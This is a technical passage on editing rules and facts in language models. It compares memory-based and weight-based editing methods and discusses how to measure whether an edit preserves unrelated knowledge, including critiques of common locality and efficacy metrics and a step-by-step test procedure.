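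| Faulty inference, pump | 1.41 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Modus tollens, medical | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither bleeding nor swelling | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No radius gives the right result for all four, because modus tollens about a scan is closer to the key than the same faulty inference about a pump.

GRACE adjusts its radii as edits arrive. If a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same answer, the old entry's radius grows. If the answers differ, both entries get a radius of half the distance between them. An editor could protect modus tollens by giving it its own entry, but both radii would shrink to 0.5 and the pump case would then need a third entry. Adding an entry for the scan with neither sign would be worse, because its distance from the key is zero. Both radii would become zero, and neither entry would ever apply.

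On a small question-answering model, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 edits with 137 entries. After all the edits, the model scored 96% on the edited questions, and its score on its original test questions fell from 72% to 69%. Larger starting radii helped with unseen rewordings but did more damage elsewhere. The researchers also note that GRACE doesn't update facts that follow from an edit. If an edit changes the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

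The radius is also hard to carry over from one set-up to another. Hartvigsen and colleagues used straight-line distance and tried starting values such as 0.1 and 3. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses cosine distance with a starting radius of 1. If that distance is one minus the cosine, as it usually is, a new entry covers every state less than 90 degrees from its key.

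### A side memory with a router

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, store edits in a copy of one layer's second feed-forward matrix. If W is the original matrix, W′ the edited copy and k the incoming key, the router calculates

score = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

and uses the copy if the score is above a threshold. This is the distance by which the edit would move the item's value, the same quantity as in the earlier calculation of interference. The router therefore removes small disturbances completely and lets large ones through in full. In the four-neuron example, a rank-one edit moves the pump case and modus tollens equally far, so no threshold separates them.

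WISE can do better than this because it trains the copy to keep the scores apart. The training loss penalises high scores on unrelated examples, low scores on edited ones and too small a gap between the two. An editor could include modus tollens among the unrelated examples. The threshold is the lowest score of any stored edit, so one weakly stored edit lowers it for all inputs and lets more of them through the gate.

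These results are for LLaMA-2-7B on ZsRE, the set of factual questions. DEFER is modelled on SERAC, which has a trained scope classifier.

| Method | 1 edit: efficacy | Generality (rewordings) | Locality | 1,000 edits: efficacy | Generality (rewordings) | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85% | 80% | 99% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| DEFER | 68% | 58% | 56% | 3% | 3% | 74% |
| GRACE | 99% | 36% | 100% | 93% | 8% | 100% |
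| WISE | 98% | 92% | 100% | 77% | 72% | 100% |

GRACE's gate is much narrower in this test than its original results suggest. The stream of edits in the original main test apparently included many wordings of the same questions, which let GRACE widen its entries, while this test supplied one wording for each edit. Wang, Li and colleagues also suspect that the last token's state is a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

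WISE's perfect locality score comes from an easy test. In one example, the edit concerns the continent of Berkner Island, and the question whose answer should stay the same is who gets the golden boot in a tie. Such questions are much easier to exclude than prompts that share words with the edit. Removing the routing loss lowered locality after 1,000 edits from 100% to 72% but raised efficacy from 77% to 84%, so keeping the gate accurate made the edits harder to store.

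Interference also returns inside the side memory, because all the edits share it. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, retested the first 50 WISE edits after 3,000 had been made. Efficacy had fallen by 36% and generality by 33%. In one example, an edit gave "Swan River" as the water by Smith Mountain Dam, the next gave "Smith River", and the model then answered "Smithan River". The two edits used different wordings of the same question, so the later answer should arguably have replaced the earlier one, but "Smithan River" is wrong either way.

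KDE keeps each new edit at right angles to the inputs of earlier ones. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, it had 95% efficacy, 86% generality and 94% locality. WISE can also spread its edits over several side memories, with a router choosing the one with the highest score. After 3,000 edits, it averaged 73% across the three measures, but would have averaged 82% if the router had always chosen correctly.

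### A separate model with a scope classifier

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SERAC, which stores edits as text and uses three networks. A scope classifier estimates the probability that a query falls under each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small second model answers, using the query and the edit with the highest probability. Otherwise, the original model answers.

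The classifier learns scope from examples, so it can in principle learn distinctions that a distance in the original model's hidden states misses. It needs a set of edits with in-scope and out-of-scope queries for training. Mitchell and colleagues included hard cases of both kinds. After an edit to the class of the submarine USS Lawrence, for example, a true-or-false question about its class is in scope, but the class of USS Sumner isn't. They also used a fact-checking task in which an edit is a piece of evidence. The classifier made the right decision this often:

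| Query | Question answering | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | 85.5% | – |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 70.6% |

The second model answered 98.7% of the hard in-scope questions correctly when it received them, so deciding which queries belong to an edit was harder than answering them. On fact-checking, the gate wrongly opened for nearly 30% of the hard out-of-scope claims. Many of these differ from the evidence only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths versus 111,000. A classifier that turns each text into a single vector before comparing them tends to lose such details. When Mitchell and colleagues used a slower classifier that reads both texts together, the share of out-of-scope answers that changed fell from 24.7% to 7.4%. The aneurysm correction also depends on a few words,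 so it would probably need the slower classifier.

Even a small error rate matters if most queries have nothing to do with the edit. Suppose 1,000 of every million queries fall under the rule, and these are all hard cases while the rest are easy. Based on the question-answering figures, the gate would catch 855 of the 1,000 and wrongly catch about 4,000 others. Most of those 4,000 would get worse answers, since the second model got only 12.3% of the easy out-of-scope questions right. Each additional edit also gives an unrelated query another chance to exceed the threshold.

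### The new rule in the prompt

The simplest way to store the new rule is as a sentence in the prompt. If the sentence is always there, the editor needs no separate gate, because the language model determines whether the rule applies. With hundreds of rules, the editor has to retrieve the relevant ones for each query, so it needs a gate again.

Even when the classifier correctly recognizes that a query falls under the new rule, the model may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues tested a version of SERAC that used the same classifier but gave the retrieved edit to the original model. It succeeded on 27.8% of the in-scope queries in the hard question-answering test, compared with 91.3% for SERAC. The original model had learned to answer questions from memory and had not been trained to use an edit in its prompt.

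Newer models follow such instructions more often. In the earlier comparison with DMLE, Qwen2.5-7B usually repeated a rule stated in its prompt but applied it correctly to new numbers only about half the time. That comparison didn't measure how often a rule in the prompt changed answers to unrelated questions.

### Legal, medical and historical rules

Zhou and colleagues built their RuleEdit benchmark (a different one from the formulas in the DMLE experiment) to test whether an edited rule reaches the cases that follow from it. Its rules come from three fields:

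- A legal rule gives the penalty for deliberately destroying valuable property, and a derived case asks what penalty Tom faces for destroying property worth $10,000.
- A medical rule states that anticoagulants prevent blood clots, and a case asks about the effect of warfarin.
- A historical rule states that Giorgio Morini played for A.C. Milan from 1976 to 1981, and a case asks about 1979 to 1980. (By the definitions used here, this is closer to a fact with a time range.)

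Legal rules have an average of 10.0 cases each, medical rules 5.5 and historical rules 13.4. The mixed set has 9,450 rules, a third from each field, with an average of 9.6 cases per rule. A language model wrote many of the rules and cases, and three annotators checked the data.

Zhou and colleagues argue against editing the cases one by one. When they edited cases this way with ROME on LLaMA-2-7B, success fell from 93.33% to 6.44% as the edits accumulated, and a reasoning score based on school mathematics problems fell from 97.65% to zero. (LLaMA-2-7B is much weaker than that at mathematics, so the score is probably relative to the unedited model.) But ROME also collapsed when they edited only the rules. The damage seems to come from making many ROME edits in a row, and the advantage of editing rules is that it takes about a tenth as many edits.

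Their own method, Rule-Transfer Editing (RTE), leaves the language model frozen and works in three steps:

1. A network based on T5, a smaller language model, compresses each rule into a learned prefix, a set of attention keys and values for every layer. The prefixes go into a store called the RuleBank.
2. For each query, a second network compares the query with all the stored rules and blends their prefixes into one, giving more weight to the relevant rules.
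3. The language model processes the query with this prefix in front of it, as if it had already read some extra tokens.

They trained the two added networks on 90% of the rules. The training rewarded correct answers about the rule itself, rewordings of it and cases derived from it, so the networks could learn to get from a rule to a case. The next table gives results on the mixed set after 100 rule edits to LLaMA-2-7B. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the right answer.

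| Method | Efficacy | Generality (rewordings) | Portability (derived cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6.1% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| MEND | 11.7% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| LoRA | 1.5% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| GRACE | 94.0% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| RTE | 44.7% | 40.7% | 44.3% |

GRACE recalls almost every rule in the wording used for the edit but almost never applies one to a case, so as a rule editor it does little more than store the sentence. RTE does about as well on cases as on rules. After all the test rules were added, it still scored 39.3% on derived cases, compared with 11.2% for the next best method.

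These scores are lower when an answer has to match exactly. RTE then got 21% of the rules and 26% of the cases right after 100 edits. The gap between F1 and exact match is largest for law, where F1 on the rules was 53.9% after all the edits, but only 8.9% of the answers were exact. Many penalties share phrases such as "imprisonment of up to three years", so an answer can get a high F1 score even if it gives the wrong prison term.

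Weight edits weren't always worse than RTE on derived cases. After three edits on the mixed set, ROME scored 95.3% on these cases and RTE scored 68.7%. However, three rules are too few for a reliable comparison, and ROME scored only 5.9% on the legal set after three edits. RTE's advantage is clearest over long series of edits.

The benchmark measures efficacy, generality over rewordings and portability, but not locality. This is a serious gap for RTE, which has no gate and adds a blended prefix to every query. Even with frozen weights, the prefix can change answers by changing what attention reads. A question about cooking would get a prefix blended from whichever legal and medical rules seemed most relevant. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a gate in future work, and until someone does, their results can't show whether RTE preserves the other rules.

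### Training only a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning is a compromise between a separate store and ordinary training. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with 1.3 billion weights and a memory layer in place of one feed-forward block. The layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer reads the 32 best-matching slots for each of four sets of queries and combines their values.

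Training every slot that a new fact reads still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar and other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot by

(share of the new batch's reads) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

where N is the number of background batches of ordinary text and n is how many of them read the slot. If every background batch reads a slot, its score is zero, however heavily the new fact uses it. Each training step changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots.

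In one experiment, a model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and was then tested on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, for the same amount of new learning. When the settings of each method were varied, sparse memory still gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

The background text serves the same purpose as the sample of old keys in MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and it may also give little protection to a rare pattern such as modus tollens. When Lin and colleagues replaced the background text with the trivia questions themselves, the model forgot significantly more.

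Most existing models have no memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, fitted them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B by replacing three feed-forward blocks and retraining the new parts on general conversations. In a follow-up by the same four researchers, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, found it better to keep the original blocks and add the memory beside them. They trained each version on 60,000 medical exam questions:

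| Method | Medical exam | Trivia questions | Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, replacing blocks | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Sparse memory, added beside blocks | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Added memory caused almost no forgetting, but the model also learned only about half as much as with LoRA. LoRA might also have caused less forgetting if training had stopped earlier, so this result is weaker evidence for sparse updates than that of Lin and colleagues, who compared forgetting at equal amounts of learning. None of these experiments tested whether the model applies a changed rule to new cases while a similar rule stays the same.

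### Storage, speed and auditing

Separate stores take up space and usually slow the model down, while a ROME edit does neither once it is in the weights. The space and speed figures in the table come from different models and are only a rough guide.

| Method | What decides whether the edit applies | Extra storage | Speed | Removing one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Overlap between keys | None | Unchanged | Subtract a saved change, or rebuild |
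| GRACE | Distance from a stored key | About 1,500 numbers per entry | 32% slower | Delete its entry |
| WISE | Size of the change in one layer's output | 0.64% more weights | About 3% slower | Rebuild the side memory |
| SERAC | Trained classifier | 3 KB per edit, plus two models | 5 to 12 ms slower when the original model answers factual queries | Delete its text |
| Rule in the prompt | The language model, or a retrieval step | The text of the rule | Longer prompts | Delete its text |
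| RTE | Learned weighting of all the rules | One prefix per rule, plus two networks | Two extra networks run | Delete its prefix |
| Added sparse memory | Match between the query and slot keys | 10.5% more weights | An extra lookup in three layers | Retrain the slots |

SERAC can noticeably slow down a small model. With the more careful classifier, it took 19 milliseconds for a fact-checking query that the original model handled in 7. On question answering, it could be faster than the original, at 31 milliseconds instead of 87, because its second model was smaller. RTE's prefixes could also be too large. By the dimensions that Zhou and colleagues give, one rule for LLaMA-2-7B would take at least 6 million numbers, about as much space as several thousand SERAC edits.

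The clearest advantage of separate stores is that they are easier to audit. An editor can read every rule in a prompt or in SERAC's memory, and can apply SERAC edits in any order with the same result. GRACE's vectors aren't readable, but each entry has a known origin. Deleting an entry can undo several edits, though, since the 137 entries in the T5 experiment averaged about seven edits each. WISE mixes its edits in one matrix, so an editor can switch them all off but can't easily remove one.

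With GRACE or SERAC, the editor can also log which entry each query triggered. If the aneurysm edit starts to affect modus tollens, the log will show that those questions triggered it, and the editor can narrow its gate or add training examples. Missed cases are harder to find because a pump question that never triggers the edit looks like any unrelated query in the log.

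## Testing whether the other rules survived

To find out whether the model still applies modus tollens after the aneurysm correction, an editor has to test the model before and after the edit. Suppose the original model correctly answers 80 of 100 control questions that the edit should not affect. After the edit, the model gets 8 of those 80 wrong but 7 of the other 20 right.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
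|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong before the edit | 7 | 13 |

Accuracy fell from 80% to 79%, but at least 15 of the 100 answers changed, because 8 correct answers became wrong and 7 wrong answers became correct. The model kept 90% of its correct answers (72 of 80). It kept at most 85% of all its answers, and fewer if its wrong answers changed on any of the 13 questions it got wrong both times.

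A paper could report any of these three percentages as "locality". Hsueh and colleagues count only questions that the original model answered correctly, which gives 90%. *MetaKE* (2026) checks whether the edited model's most probable answer is the same as the original model's, which gives 85% or less. Many benchmarks compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's reference answers, which gives 79%.

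### Why reference answers mislead

Liu, Xu and colleagues examined this last practice in January 2026. Their paper, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, uses the example of an edit that moves Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mike also works at the Illinois Institute, and the edit should leave that fact alone. Researchers commonly score the question about Mike in one of three ways:

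- Exact match accepts only the text "Illinois Institute of Technology".
- Token match feeds the model the question followed by the reference answer, and counts the positions at which the model's most probable next token is the right one.
- Comparison checks whether the model finds the Illinois answer more probable than the Massachusetts one.

Exact match rejects a correct answer that is worded differently. Token match gives credit for fluency, since a model given "Illinois Institute of" will probably predict "Technology" whoever the question is about. Comparison detects only a shift towards one particular wrong answer. An edited model whose most probable answer for Mike is now a bakery still passes if it assigns a higher probability to Illinois than to Massachusetts.

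All three also assume that the original model knew the reference answer. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE and had another language model judge the answers. About 33% agreed with the reference. Token match was 40.6% on the questions where the answer agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so it barely distinguished what the model knew from what it didn't. On CounterFact, 51% of the answers agreed. The comparison score was 97.6% on the questions where they agreed and 81.2% on the rest.

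The comparison score can miss a lot of damage. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about small artificial worlds with 200 entities and 50 relations, then edited the models with ROME. In one 12-layer model, 82% of the other facts about the edited subject passed the comparison with the new object, but the model still gave the correct answer for only 25% of them.

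### Comparing outputs before and after

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original and leaving reference answers out. Both models read the same question, and the experimenter records the probability each gives to every possible next token. If p is the original model's distribution and q the edited model's, one measure of the change is the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of

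p × log(p/q)

It is zero if nothing has changed. The other measure is easier to interpret. It takes the k most probable tokens in each model and calculates

overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k

If four of the top five tokens are the same, the overlap is 80%. With k = 1, the measure is the share of questions whose top token stayed the same. Using KL divergence is an older idea, and Hsueh and colleagues list a 2023 benchmark, CounterFact+, that applies it to neighbouring facts.

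Liu and colleagues tested which scores respond to damage by making 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct in a single MEMIT batch. They varied λ, the penalty on disturbing old keys.

| λ | Exact match | Comparison | KL divergence | Top token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
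| 15,000 (usual) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

From the strongest penalty to the weakest, the comparison score falls by 2.6 points, while the share of unchanged top tokens falls by 21.3 points. Exact match is higher after every edit than before. On ZsRE, token match also rises, from 38.5% to 43.4% at the usual λ, although the top token stays the same for only 43.6% of the questions.

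The choice of score also affects which editing method looks best. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both datasets and measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones). τ averaged 0.10 for scores that use reference answers and 0.82 for the before-and-after measures. On ZsRE, AdaEdit had the highest token match, at 48.0%, but kept the original top token for only 13.8% of the questions.

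The new measures also have a weakness, because they look only at the first token after the question. If the model used to begin its answer with "Mike works at" and now begins with "Illinois", the top token has changed even though the answer is the same. The edits may well have taught the model to answer in the benchmark's short style, which would explain both the better token match and some of the apparent damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the last position doesn't capture alternative valid continuations.

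A measure can also respond strongly to λ without tracking lost knowledge, since λ controls how far the internal values move and some of that movement is harmless. The comparison score still put all the settings in the right order on Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell from 85.5% to 68.5% over the same range of λ. The before-and-after comparison is probably most useful to an editor for finding the questions on which something changed. Someone still has to read those answers to see whether the change matters.

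### Controls that share words with the edit

The result also depends on which control questions the editor chooses. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether an edit disturbs other questions more when they share its wording. They made 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and used two sets of control questions for each edit. The first set reused the edit's prompt with a different subject. For the second, a language model rewrote the control questions to ask for the same facts in words as unlike the edit's as possible.

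| After 2,000 edits | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability moved among the leading candidates | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| An edited answer among the top 20 tokens | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| An edited answer among the top 100 tokens | 14.2% | 7.2% |

The damage is already severe without shared wording, and shared wording adds about seven points. Some of this gap might come from the rewriting, which could have produced less natural prompts, but the gap appears in almost every measure. The last two rows also help explain why comparison scores miss so much of the damage. The top answer changed on more than half of the similar prompts, but an edited answer rarely ranked near the top, so most of the new top answers were something else.

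Rizwan and colleagues trace the effect to the models' internal representations. At every depth, a sentence's representation could be closer to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning than to that of its own paraphrase. This is a particular problem for the aneurysm correction, because the question that tests modus tollens can have almost the same wording as the question whose answer the edit changes.

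An edit can damage facts that share its subject much more than facts that share other words with it. In the artificial worlds that Takahashi and colleagues built, a ROME edit preserved at least 99% of the facts that shared only the edited relation, but between 17% and 57% of the other facts about the edited subject, depending on the model. The facts it damaged tended to have relations similar to the edited one. In the worlds where a few entities had most of the connections, as in real data, editing a well-connected subject did the most damage.

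The standard neighbours in CounterFact have a different subject from the edited fact but the same relation, so they may be among the controls that a single edit is least likely to disturb. A harder set would include other facts about the same subject. Hsueh and colleagues describe another hard test, from Yao and colleagues, which puts the edited fact before an unrelated question to see whether it changes the model's answer.

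### Supplying the answer token by token

Like token match, the usual test of efficacy can give a wrong formula a high score. It uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. Suppose an editor tries to change the geometric mean from √(a×b) to √(a+b), which takes six tokens: √, (, a, +, b and ). A model that still prefers √(a×b) gets only the fourth token wrong. The tester then supplies the plus sign, and the model scores 83%, or five tokens out of six, on a rule it hasn't learned.

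Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such practices inflate results. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, using a fresh copy of the model for each edit. Six methods that score about 96% in the usual tests averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B when the model had to write its own answers.

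To find the causes, they tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of the questions, changing the test in several ways. The next table arranges their results so that each row adds one change to the row above.

| How the test scores the edited question | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test, with teacher forcing | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
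| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| No cut-off at the length of the right answer | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The usual test cuts off the model's output at the length of the right answer and ignores whatever the model writes after that. Of the 43 points ROME loses, about 23 come from removing this cut-off and about 8 from ending teacher forcing. One edited model correctly named Mary Kom and then kept writing about her qualifying for the Olympics. Another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the right answer was "April 1st".

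How serious this is depends on what the model writes after the answer. A model that gives the right name and then repeats it has learned the fact but fails to stop, while one that goes on to contradict itself may mislead a user. The gap also varies by dataset. On CounterFact, ROME's efficacy on Llama 3 8B fell only from 99.9% to 87.7% under the stricter test. GRACE's collapse fits the earlier finding that its gate is very narrow, since adding instructions to the question made it lose most of its edits.

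Yang and colleagues found the same inflation in locality after long series of edits. After 1,000 sequential edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE had a locality of 67.6% in the usual test and 18.4% in the stricter one. GRACE scored 100% in both, but with free generation the model edited with it gave the new answer to only 1.5% of the edited questions.

Free generation matters for testing rules even when the answer is a single word, because a model may reason through the aneurysm question over several sentences before it answers N/A. If the test supplied correct reasoning up to the last word, it would check very little of the edit.

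### Do edits work through shortcuts?

A more fundamental criticism is that an edit may attach an answer to a name without changing the model's underlying knowledge. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone finds a tiny change to an input that makes a network give a chosen output. Both methods look for the easiest way to produce a target output, which may have little to do with meaning.

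The researchers used negation to test whether the other rules survived. For example, after an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also tried the reverse, editing the model with the "is not" sentence and testing it with the plain one. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct produced the edit's target after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit. MQuAKE and Wiki-CounterFact are two other sets of facts.

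| Dataset | Edit with "is", ask "is" | Edit with "is", ask "is not" | Edit with "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

Liu and colleagues also tested eight other methods, which gave broadly similar results. They conclude that all nine collapse on all four datasets, but that overstates the results in the second column. On Wiki-CounterFact, the Llama models wrongly repeated the new answer after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases.

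The failure in the last column is harder to dismiss. An edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English is consistent with the model's original answer, "French", so that answer should not have changed. But after CounterFact edits of this kind, the model answered with the negated target ("English" in this example) 83% of the time.

A simple explanation is that these methods read the key at the end of the subject's name, before the "not" in the Darrieux sentence, so the edited matrix returns the same new value with or without the negation. Only later parts of the network can take the negation into account. An edit to the aneurysm inference that reads its key at the end of the prompt wouldn't have this particular problem, because the model would already have processed "no bleeding".

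The original model may also be partly responsible for the failure. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that unedited models score only about 50% on negated prompts, and attributes this to attention shortcuts that favour the positive answer. Liu and colleagues' main results don't show how often the unedited models said "French" after "is not", so we can't tell how much of the failure the edits caused. A prompt ending in "is not" also has many correct completions, so *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) checks whether a model repeats its own answer to the positive question, and separately whether the new answer is at least of the right kind.

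In their second test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues asked the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer directly in 93.4% of cases but accepted the matching statement in only 37.3%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model usually rejected statements containing the answer it had just learned. There were exceptions, such as the EMMET method on MQuAKE, which scored 74.1% on the true-or-false questions and 38.2% on the direct ones.

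These results are good evidence that efficacy scores overstate what edits of this type achieve, but weaker evidence that precise editing can't work in principle, because all nine methods belong to the same family. Slocum and colleagues use a different approach, training on synthetic documents, which gives a model far more varied evidence about a new fact. Liu and colleagues also caution that passing their tests wouldn't guarantee that an edit depends on meaning.

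Developers of editing methods have answered these criticisms only in part. Ikram and colleagues scored CrispEdit on answers the model wrote itself. *SCAN* (2026) adds a general test such as MMLU to the three usual measures, and *MetaKE* uses the original model's answers as the reference for locality. But in both of these papers, and in Liang and colleagues' work on Mu-Edit, efficacy still means that the new answer is the most probable one. Their definitions include no negated or true-or-false questions.

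### Locality for moral judgements

Moral judgements are harder to test, because the right answers to neighbouring questions are less clear. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 1,200 edits, divided among four ethical theories. One edit makes cheating on an exam an example of "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Each edit comes with ten neighbourhood prompts about similar actions to which the old judgement should still apply. For example, after an edit that makes neglecting one's duties a sign of "autonomy", the model should still label similar actions as irresponsible.

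Ripa and Davies first checked whether the model's answers to these prompts stayed the same. Every method got a perfect score, so they measured the average change in the answer's probability instead. For GPT-2 XL, the change was 0.0004 with ROME, 0.0009 with LoRA and 0.0027 with IKE, a method that puts examples of the edit in the prompt. SERAC caused no measurable change.

Ripa and Davies doubt that their prompts and score are adequate, even though these figures look excellent. One likely problem is that a specific word such as "irresponsibility" may start with a very low probability. If it falls from 0.002 to 0.001, the model has become half as likely to make that judgement, but the score has moved by only 0.001. Dividing the change by the original probability, or comparing the ranks of several judgements, would be more informative.

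The benchmark could also support a better test of rules. It contains broad actions, such as keeping promises, and ten specific versions of each, such as keeping a promise to a friend in difficult circumstances. Ripa and Davies edited and tested the two levels separately. Editing the broad judgement and then testing the specific ones would show whether the edit had changed a moral rule or only the model's response to one sentence. Even when prompts were only reworded, ROME's edits did not always carry over. They held for 79% of prompts with a different verb but only 27% with a different description of the action, presumably because ROME's key came from that description.

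### A test procedure

The editor should write the questions before making the edit, then ask both the original and the edited model. Both models should generate free-form answers with random sampling switched off, so that any difference comes from the edit. Saving the probabilities of the top 20 or so tokens also helps, because they can reveal a shift before any answer changes.

A small set of questions gives only weak evidence that a rule survived. If an edited model correctly answers all of 10 randomly chosen modus tollens questions, it could still fail up to 26% of such questions (at 95% confidence). If it correctly answers all of 100, the limit is about 3%.

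The tests below run from the edit outwards, using the aneurysm correction as the example.

1. The edited item. Ask the original question, with and without ordinary instructions in front of it. If the model still says that there is no aneurysm, the edit is too weak, perhaps because the penalty on changing old values is too high or the projection removed most of the key. With a separate store, the gate may not have opened. If the model says N/A and then argues for the old conclusion, the edit has probably changed only the start of the answer.

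2. Rewordings. Change the vocabulary and the order of the premises, and include a true-or-false version. If ordinary rewordings fail, the edit depends too closely on one key, or the gate is too narrow. If only the true-or-false version fails, the edit may have attached an answer to a type of question without changing the inference.

3. New cases of the same rule. The pump and its alarm belong here, along with cases from law, cooking or anything else far from medicine. Failure suggests that these cases have very different keys from the medical one, so the edit needs examples from more subjects. It can also mean that the protected sample contained cases of the faulty inference.

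4. Entailed relations, taken from the list drawn up with the edit's scope. The model should no longer predict bleeding for every aneurysm. If it does, that relation probably relies on other weights, or needs a change in a different direction, and the editor has to correct it separately.

5. Rules with similar wording. Ask a modus tollens question that differs from the edited one only by the missing "or swelling", and another about a scan with neither sign. Then ask both again in completely different words. If only the similar versions fail, shared wording is the likely cause, and adding such prompts to the protected sample may help. If all of them fail, look at the wrong answers. A model that now says N/A to everything has picked up a general bias, while a mixture of errors points to damage in the inference itself.

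6. Rules with nearby circuits. Choose inference patterns whose circuits were close to the edited one before the edit, but whose questions share few words with it, and add some patterns with distant circuits for comparison. If the nearby patterns suffer more, shared components are probably responsible, and separating the circuits first or editing other layers may help. If the distant ones suffer just as much, the damage is more general.

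7. Unrelated abilities. Test school mathematics, general knowledge, summarising and the prediction of ordinary text. A drop here usually means that the edit was too large or changed directions that the whole network relies on. The editor should check the size of the change and try a smaller one. A good result here doesn't cancel out failures on the similar rules.

8. The same tests after further edits. Yang and colleagues applied 100 edits to Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20 with MEMIT and retested the earlier batches each time. The first batch scored well initially, then declined sharply as the others followed. If the aneurysm error returns, a later edit has probably overwritten the correction, and comparing their keys may identify which one. If the correction holds but modus tollens gradually fails, small disturbances are probably accumulating, which calls for a fresh batch from the original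 weights.
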